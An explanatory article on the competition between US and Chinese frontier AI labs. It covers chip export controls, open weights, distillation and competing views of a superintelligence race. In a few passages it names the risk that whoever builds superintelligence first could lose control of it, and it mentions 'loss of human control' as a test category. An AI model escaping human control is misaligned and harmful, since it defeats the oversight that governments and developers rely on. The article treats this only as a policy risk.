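# Competition between Chinese and US AI labs and the race at the frontier

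## The labs, the governments and what they compete over

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. US companies have led since 2023, with Chinese companies a varying number of months behind. Much of the competition is ordinary commercial rivalry over customers and prices. Both governments are also involved, because each sees AI as important to its economy and armed forces, and because some people in the field expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work.

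The rivalry centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and operate a computer. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text, code and images through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Capability keeps rising, so no model stays at the frontier for long. People usually measure the gap between the two countries as a lag, the number of months between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.

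### The developers

In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a US field that divides neatly into two groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as makers of AI models, while Google, Meta and a few other technology giants already had other businesses. Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 set off the present boom. Its strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra.
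- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. The newest is Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026.
- Google, the search and advertising company, develops its Gemini models at its laboratory Google DeepMind and has reached Gemini 4.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. It released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 and had Grok 4.8 on the way in November.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, brought out Muse Wonder in the autumn of 2026.

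The Chinese field is larger, and its members have more varied origins.

- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, a firm that trades by mathematical models. Its latest model is V4.1-Flash-1017, from October 2026. The company promised quicker work and shorter outputs than before, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).
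- Moonshot AI is a start-up that makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion parameters, came out in October 2026, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported.
- Zhipu AI, a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the name Z.ai abroad. In November 2026 it opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
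- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. It launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).
- ByteDance owns TikTok. It put its Doubao Seed 2.1 models into its own apps in June 2026 and sells other companies access to them, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews.
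- MiniMax, a start-up, released M4 in December 2026.
- Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and a large games business. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November.
- Xiaomi sells phones, household electronics and electric cars. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from September 2026, is the subject of Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*.

Even this list leaves out seven of the Chinese developers that Gul names, including Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan, which entered only in June 2026. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building large language models from scratch, which would look odd in the United States.

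The US government decides which chips US companies may sell to China, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from both countries. The Chinese government publishes national plans for the industry and requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. People disagree about how much of Chinese companies' success is due to those plans.

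### Open and closed weights

A developer with a finished model can sell access to it or publish the model itself. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model's numerical weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can then watch for misuse, change the price or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, change and run the model, though one with trillions of parameters needs a rack of specialised chips. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Companies often call such models "open source", though they seldom publish the training data.

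Most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading US models do not. Commercial position probably explains most of the difference. A company with the best model can charge for it, and publishing the weights would give up that income and hand the product to rivals. A company some months behind has less to lose and can gain users by publishing. A European bank may refuse to send its data to servers in China, but it can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines. The bank then uses none of the developer's chips, which matters to companies that are short of them. Gul also sees a difference in aims, with US labs making "moonshot attempts" at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, while China cares more about practical applications and spreading the technology through its economy. US labs also cite safety as a reason for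 keeping their weights closed, since nobody can recall weights once they are public and users can train away a model's refusals.

The Chinese companies' behaviour fits the commercial explanation fairly well. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, its strongest model, and promised smaller versions instead. Tencent published Hy4 sixteen days after announcing it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service and scheduled the release of its weights for a week and a half later, and MiniMax planned to release M4's weights some weeks after launch, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Such delays give a company's own service a short head start over others who might host the model.

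DeepSeek has now also set safety conditions for releasing model weights. Under a policy dated December 2026, it compares each new model with the strongest existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. It can freely release a model weaker than the best open one. A model that reaches the global frontier in any of these areas stays closed unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient margin below its own red lines. The company remains committed to open weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), though no longer for every model it might build.

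### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. More compute allows larger models, longer training runs and more experiments. Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve at once. Chinese developers speak openly about lacking it. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints" and said it had designed the model to run on several makes of chip, including Huawei's, so that it could use whatever it could get. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 a mark of 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. The article otherwise celebrates Chinese chips, which makes the admission somewhat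 more credible.

Zhipu has tried to get more out of a smaller model. Its existing base model has 745 billion parameters, but the company claims that GLM-5.4 performs at the level of models with two to three trillion, according to 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*. In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reported for the financial outlet Yicai that Zhipu's managers also expected to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December.

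The shortage is partly a deliberate result of US policy. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. Washington introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. They rest on the idea that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold, because researchers move between countries and ideas appear in published papers, but the best chips come from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries.

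In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's ability at a fraction of the original cost, and the developer needs only the first model's outputs, not its weights. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's closed model through ordinary customer accounts, which US labs forbid in their terms of service. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, they may be able to follow the US leaders closely but still find it hard to pass them.

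### How DeepSeek-R1 made the competition public

Before 2025 few people outside the industry paid attention to Chinese models. On 20 January of that year DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers (DeepSeek, 2025). OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this type, o1, only four months earlier. R1 came close to it on mathematics and coding tests, at a much lower price and with open weights. DeepSeek had also reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many readers took it for the whole cost. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart. On 27 January investors sold technology shares heavily because they were no longer sure that AI would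 need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day, and Gul puts the loss across US technology stocks at $1 trillion. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for US industry. "DeepSeek moment" has since become a stock phrase for any Chinese model that surprises Americans. The South China Morning Post applied it to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026).

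### Four meanings of "the race"

When politicians, executives and researchers speak of "the AI race", they can mean any of four contests. A country may lead in one and trail in another, so it helps to distinguish them.

The most familiar contest is to have the best model. Developers and outside testers compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Leadership can change quickly. Among Chinese developers alone, Xiaomi, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax each had some claim to first place between late September and early December 2026, in several cases based on their own figures. The best model also depends on the task. Franzen relays results in which Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at operating business software but falls far behind it at scientific computing.

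The most capable model isn't necessarily the most widely used, because many customers want one that is good enough and cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi charge even less. According to Gul, within a year of its first release, Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of all text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around on price, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and the large companies that buy straight from an AI lab.

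For defence officials, the race is about whose armed forces and intelligence agencies gain more from AI, for instance in cyber operations or in choosing targets. The US government justified its chip controls largely on military grounds. Public benchmarks give only indirect evidence of military advantage, since an army has to obtain a model, adapt it and trust it before it can benefit. But some civilian skills also have military uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, made some of its largest gains in software security, and the ability to find flaws in a program can be used to repair it or to break into it.

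The last contest is to be first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The stakes would be much higher than in the other contests, because if AI systems took over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. The leader might then gain power over every other state, or lose control of what it had built. People disagree about whether China is competing for superintelligence at all, and Gul's contrast between American moonshots and Chinese applications suggests that it may not be. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official who promises to win the superintelligence race may only mean that the US will sell more software.

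### The three main views

One group holds that the United States must keep its lead, because China would threaten the security and freedom of other countries if it were ahead in AI. Its members generally want strict export controls. A second group does not believe the two countries are racing each other to superintelligence. They think Chinese companies and officials mostly want useful products and economic growth, and that Americans who describe a race risk starting one. A third group thinks the greatest danger comes from the technology itself, whoever builds it. They want both countries to agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

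Some of the disagreement between them is about values, such as how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. A good deal of it turns on questions that evidence can address:

- How large is the lag, and is it growing or shrinking?
- What keeps Chinese labs close, and would tighter chip controls or a crackdown on distillation set them back?
- Does a national strategy drive the Chinese effort, or do dozens of companies mainly compete with one another?
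- Does the rivalry lead labs to cut corners on safety?
- If the two governments agreed to limits, could each check that the other was keeping them?

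## The view that the United States must keep its lead

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made the fullest public case for keeping the United States ahead. They argue that advanced AI will bring decisive military and economic power, and that an authoritarian state should not get it first. They think the US can protect its lead by controlling the supply of chips, and that a comfortable lead would give developers time to make AI safe. Someone might accept part of this argument, such as the claim that AI will decide future wars, and still doubt that chip controls can hold China back. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the US ahead, since Chinese companies sell competing models at lower prices. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead too, but its reasons and methods are partly different.

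### AI as a source of national power

Amodei calls the technology he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined 100 million such geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks AI is likely to become any nation's main source of military and economic power. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

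The best current evidence for this view comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the model allowed Firefox's developers to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. That would have been a real advantage, but far short of overwhelming military superiority, and larger gains are still only predicted.

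Amodei also thinks a tie would be dangerous. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which he wrote shortly after DeepSeek released R1, describes two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027. In a "bipolar" world, both countries have AI that surpasses nearly everyone at nearly everything. He expects China to put more of its talent and money into military uses, and China has the larger industrial base, so equality in AI could lead to Chinese dominance overall. In a "unipolar" world, only the US and its allies have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

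### Why an authoritarian government should not be first

Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest other people, and this has limited their power. Anthropic worries that AI could do this work instead. It points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Frontier models would make such a system cheaper and more thorough. China also exports surveillance technology to other governments.

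Amodei aims this argument at the Chinese government, not at Chinese researchers. He describes DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" who are "beholden to an authoritarian government". He also says that he wants China to share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, and that chip controls are meant to prevent military dominance.

He sees some of the same dangers at home. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop US agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI. This makes his position more consistent, but it also means that the value of an American lead depends on the protections Americans put in place. A writer for the technology news site 404 Media made a related complaint about the 2025 essay, preferring an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one but denying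 that these were the only choices.

### Compute as the place to defend a lead

Anthropic says Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but are short of chips. It cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

R1's low cost seemed to undermine this argument. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that labs respond by spending more, since a better model is worth more. If someone finds a way to train models with half the compute, a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival can adopt the same method and will still have ten times as many chips. Anthropic adds that labs discover such methods by running experiments, which also take compute.

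Amodei never expected the controls to block every chip. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and smugglers can hide trade on that scale. He thought AI that surpasses people would require millions of chips, and that nobody could easily hide purchases worth $10 billion or $100 billion. Analysts disagree about whether the controls work this way in practice.

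### How a lead would buy safety

Amodei gave his clearest account of this in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that if the two countries are level, each has good reason to keep advancing because the economic and military rewards are so large. The same pressure affects domestic lawmaking, where opponents of AI safety bills warn that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".

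If the US is two years ahead of China, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. It can extend its lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but speeding up uses the time that safety work needs. Amodei prefers chip controls because they widen the gap without requiring American labs to hurry. He was not confident about any of this, and said it "may be futile".

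The United States can delay development and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the delay. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the lead was "at least several months". According to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, it had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. A six-month pause might have eliminated the lead entirely.

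US labs also have to use the lead for safety, but a wide gap between the US and China does not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from rushing to beat each other. Amodei's answer is legislation, because Congress can bind every American company at once. The US and China have no authority above them, a situation he calls "Hobbesian international anarchy". His argument therefore depends on domestic regulation about as much as on chip controls.

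### Two scenarios for 2028

In its 2028 paper Anthropic describes two futures that it thinks depend on US policy in 2026.

- **A commanding lead.** The US stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese labs' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbs distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match that year's releases until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington uses its advantage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.
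- **Neck and neck.** The US leaves these routes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Chinese companies and the armed forces adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough. China gains the upper hand in several areas with slightly worse AI.

The second future looks a lot like the present, while the first would take a large change. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible". Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two countries to slow down. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but believes they are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, likened the company's policy writing to religious dogma and accused it of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

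### The Trump administration's version

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also begins by describing a race for "global dominance". It compares this race to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. The plan's strategy is to build quickly, regulate little and export a great deal. Federal agencies would repeal rules that hinder AI and could steer AI funding away from states with burdensome laws. The government would also help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. The plan calls failing to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" because other countries would turn to America's rivals.

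This is mostly a contest for customers, whereas Amodei mostly worries about who will first control an extraordinarily powerful system. Their stated policies still overlap considerably. The White House also promised to test models for national security risks, track where advanced chips end up, and keep those chips from adversaries, and Anthropic supports exporting American AI.

The differences became obvious in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported him. Reporters asked President Trump about it the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen". He wanted to preserve the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).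 The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, defended minimal regulation the same weekend.

### Chip sales and regulation

"We should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is more than seventeen times the stock that Amodei attributed to DeepSeek, though spread over many buyers. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD model, which are powerful but not the newest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in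 charge of export licensing, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In November the administration moved to block Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). So the sales have probably mattered less than the disagreement over whether to allow them.

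That disagreement is largely about timing. Nvidia argues that every chip America refuses to sell to China creates demand for Huawei's chips. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he expects the critical period in AI to come by 2030 at the latest. If AI develops like telecoms equipment, market share over decades matters most, and it may make sense to keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware. If the next few years are decisive, selling chips now helps China when it matters most. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the trade-policy view outright and compares AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons.

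Amodei wants an AI regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Trump treats competition with China as a reason to be wary of slowing American labs, while Amodei wants to hold China back so that the United States can regulate its own labs without losing its lead. By his reasoning, a government that sold China many chips and regulated little would shrink that lead and fail to use what was left of it for safety.

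### The security dilemma

The main objection to both versions is that seeking a lead for defensive reasons can leave everyone less safe. Chinese leaders can't be sure of American intentions. They can see Washington restricting their chip supply and read Anthropic's hopes for an "overwhelming AI advantage" and Amodei's wish to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. A cautious government in Beijing might respond by spending more on AI, hurrying its labs or stealing American models. Washington would then take this as proof that it was right to race. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look like aggression to the other, which responds in kind.

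AI competition seems especially prone to the security dilemma because neither side can easily tell whether the other means to use its models for defence or attack. And if a lead might become permanent, the country behind has a reason to act before that happens.

Amodei argues that the United States and China will race by default, whatever Washington does. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and its national chip fund years before the US imposed chip controls. Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and AI's benefits among its members, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

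The timing does show that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before anyone cut off its supply. But a government can want domestic chips without racing for superintelligence, and US controls may have intensified an effort they didn't start. Amodei himself allowed that the controls might be "stimulating China" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The reassurance that China could join the coalition is less convincing. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Communist Party would have to give up some of the ways it governs. It would also have to trust a much stronger America to keep its promises. A large lead would give the US leverage in talks, but also less reason to accept limits on itself.

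### What would weaken this view

Chip restrictions come closest to a clean test of this view. With remote access blocked and H200 shipments stopped, Chinese labs should find American compute harder to get in 2027. If they still stay within a few months of the frontier, compute probably matters less than Anthropic thinks, or the US can't effectively withhold it. Continued distillation would make the result harder to interpret.

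The claim about national power is harder to check. China has trailed at the frontier since 2023 without any obvious military setback, but Amodei could fairly answer that the earlier models were too weak to matter. Mythos Preview is a better test. If several months of exclusive access to such a model gave the US no lasting advantage in cyber operations, a lead of that length is worth less than he believes, but most of the relevant evidence is secret.

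The safety argument would be weaker if American labs were no more careful with a large lead over Chinese labs than with a small one. If Beijing accepted serious, verifiable limits on AI while its labs were only weeks or months behind, it would be hard to argue that Washington needs a commanding lead before it can bargain.

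## The view that there is no two-sided race to superintelligence

Almost everyone agrees that American and Chinese companies compete for customers and that both governments want a strong AI industry. But some writers deny that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think Americans largely invented that race, that American companies profit from it, and that it may become real if enough people believe in it.

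Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued along these lines for years. In an early version of the argument, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined how talk of a race might make conflict more likely and tempt developers to neglect safety. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. He is blunter in his recent book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, where he writes, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues (2025), *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He thinks only the American side has entered.

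### What the claim of a race asserts

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a view he finds in Washington that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that whoever gets there first wins a permanent strategic advantage. On this view, America's only rational course is to go as fast as it can while denying China chips and technology. A congressional commission on China followed this reasoning in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

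People who reject the idea of a two-sided race to superintelligence reject different parts of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is trying to win. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks Chinese labs are trying hard to catch up but doubts that a final victory is possible. He expects them to reach superintelligence soon after America does, ending its monopoly as happened with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence immediately gives its owner a decisive advantage. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, likewise criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

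People who hold this view also disagree about the technology. Some expect superintelligence fairly soon and fear it, while others expect AI to change the world about as quickly as electricity did. The belief that China isn't racing doesn't depend on either forecast.

### The missing competitor

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders had never made it a national target. In their view, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as a justification.

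Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute. A state-led attempt to build AGI by the American method, training ever larger models on ever more chips, would need that centralisation. Its absence is better evidence than official speeches, because a government can easily keep quiet about a goal but would struggle to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

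In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and say China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public". They also doubt that the US has raced consistently, because it repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

### How the belief could make itself true

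The self-fulfilling race resembles the security dilemma, except that it begins with a mistake. American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing to superintelligence, so they restrict its access to chips and promise to dominate AI. Chinese leaders, who had thought of AI mainly as a tool for economic growth, now see a rival that considers AI decisive and is trying to keep it from them. They begin to wonder whether the Americans are right about superintelligence, and start racing to build it, as American officials had feared.

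Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes where this might lead in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). When he wrote, each country had around a dozen major AI developers and many start-ups. If either government thought the other was pulling ahead, it might pick one or two companies and steer the best chips to them. Those companies would become targets for the other side, and neither government would want to discuss slowing down. Triolo also worries that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American labs use, if it believed those chips were about to give the United States AGI.

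American rhetoric can also weaken the position of people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for guardrails.

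A false belief could plausibly do damage in these ways, but people have been predicting the result for a long time. American politicians and executives have warned of an AI race with China since about 2017, and the main chip controls date from 2022. In 2025, Triolo thought the prophecy was already coming true. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still said only that China might feel compelled to race. If they are right that China has not started, then years of American race talk have affected Beijing less than the theory suggests. The controls may have done more to speed up Chinese technology than to change Chinese aims. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once chaired a commission that called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Triolo says Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls have hastened China's progress in AI.

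### What a real race would cost

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both governments could enter a crisis expecting to win. The third danger, which they consider the worst, is that whichever country built superintelligence first might lose control of it.

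They don't think war is likely, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. That could change if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman turn this into a general objection to racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, which is the usual reason for racing, then the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader first.

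Amodei now wants the United States to win the race with China, but he once shared some of these fears. In 2017, as Triolo points out, he warned that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

### Who gains from the story

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer, which takes this account from the New Yorker, collects many later examples of the industry invoking China. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian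 bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls talk of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support at home and possibly abroad. Politicians can use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes party leaders who present AI as a contest for national survival and then cut back any rule that might slow AI down.

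All this gives readers good reason to check what companies say about China, but it doesn't show that the companies are wrong. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as makers of fire alarms do. The companies that talk about the race also want different things. Anthropic cites it as a reason to stop chip sales to China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell more. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who spread the story sincerely believe it.

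### Spreading AI through the economy

Others accept that the two countries are rivals but argue that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. The best-known advocate of this view is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why some countries pulled ahead of others in past industrial revolutions. Ding concludes that the biggest gains came from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work in many industries. The countries that pulled ahead were the ones that spread these technologies most widely, even when a rival led in the most glamorous new industries.

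In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories more successfully. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made broader use of computers. Japan never overtook the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. Ding attributes much of the difference to training, because a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors to spread a technology.

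Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in light of much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society but think this will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. A hospital with a better diagnostic model still has to connect it to patient records, train its staff and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with the view, common among AI executives, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles.

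If they are right, a lead of a few months matters little, because businesses and public agencies take years to adopt each advance. It would also make sense for Beijing to concentrate on getting factories and hospitals to use AI, as its main national plan does. The rivalry would continue, but it would be much harder to tell who was winning. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, while researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think China is already spreading AI faster than the United States.

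The historical comparison is weakest where a small group can achieve a lot with AI. Ding's cases concern economic growth over decades, which depends on millions of workers changing how they do their jobs. An intelligence agency may need only a strong model and a small team to break into foreign networks. The comparison would also fail if AI took over AI research, since past technologies did not improve themselves.

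### Racing without saying so

CSET also replies most directly to the claim that China isn't competing for AGI. Its researchers agree that American companies have concentrated too narrowly on large language models, but they say China never gave up its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China backs several routes at once, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. If China intends to reach AGI by one of these routes, the absence of an enormous state data centre is much weaker evidence that it isn't competing. CSET helped turn Washington's attention to China, so it is defending a long-held position.

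Some official statements could be read as evidence of a race. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between two imaginary characters, a sceptic objects that being "all in on AI" isn't the same as racing toward AGI, and that Beijing in those years cared more about uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. A "believer" answers that in 2023, after ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed developing AGI itself. The sceptic seems right about the earlier statements. The 2023 statement shows interest in AGI but not a race for it, and it doesn't indicate what Beijing would do if it became convinced that superintelligence was close.

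China may also be holding back because it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. A supporter of export controls could reasonably answer that the controls are working, and that Beijing might become more ambitious with more chips.

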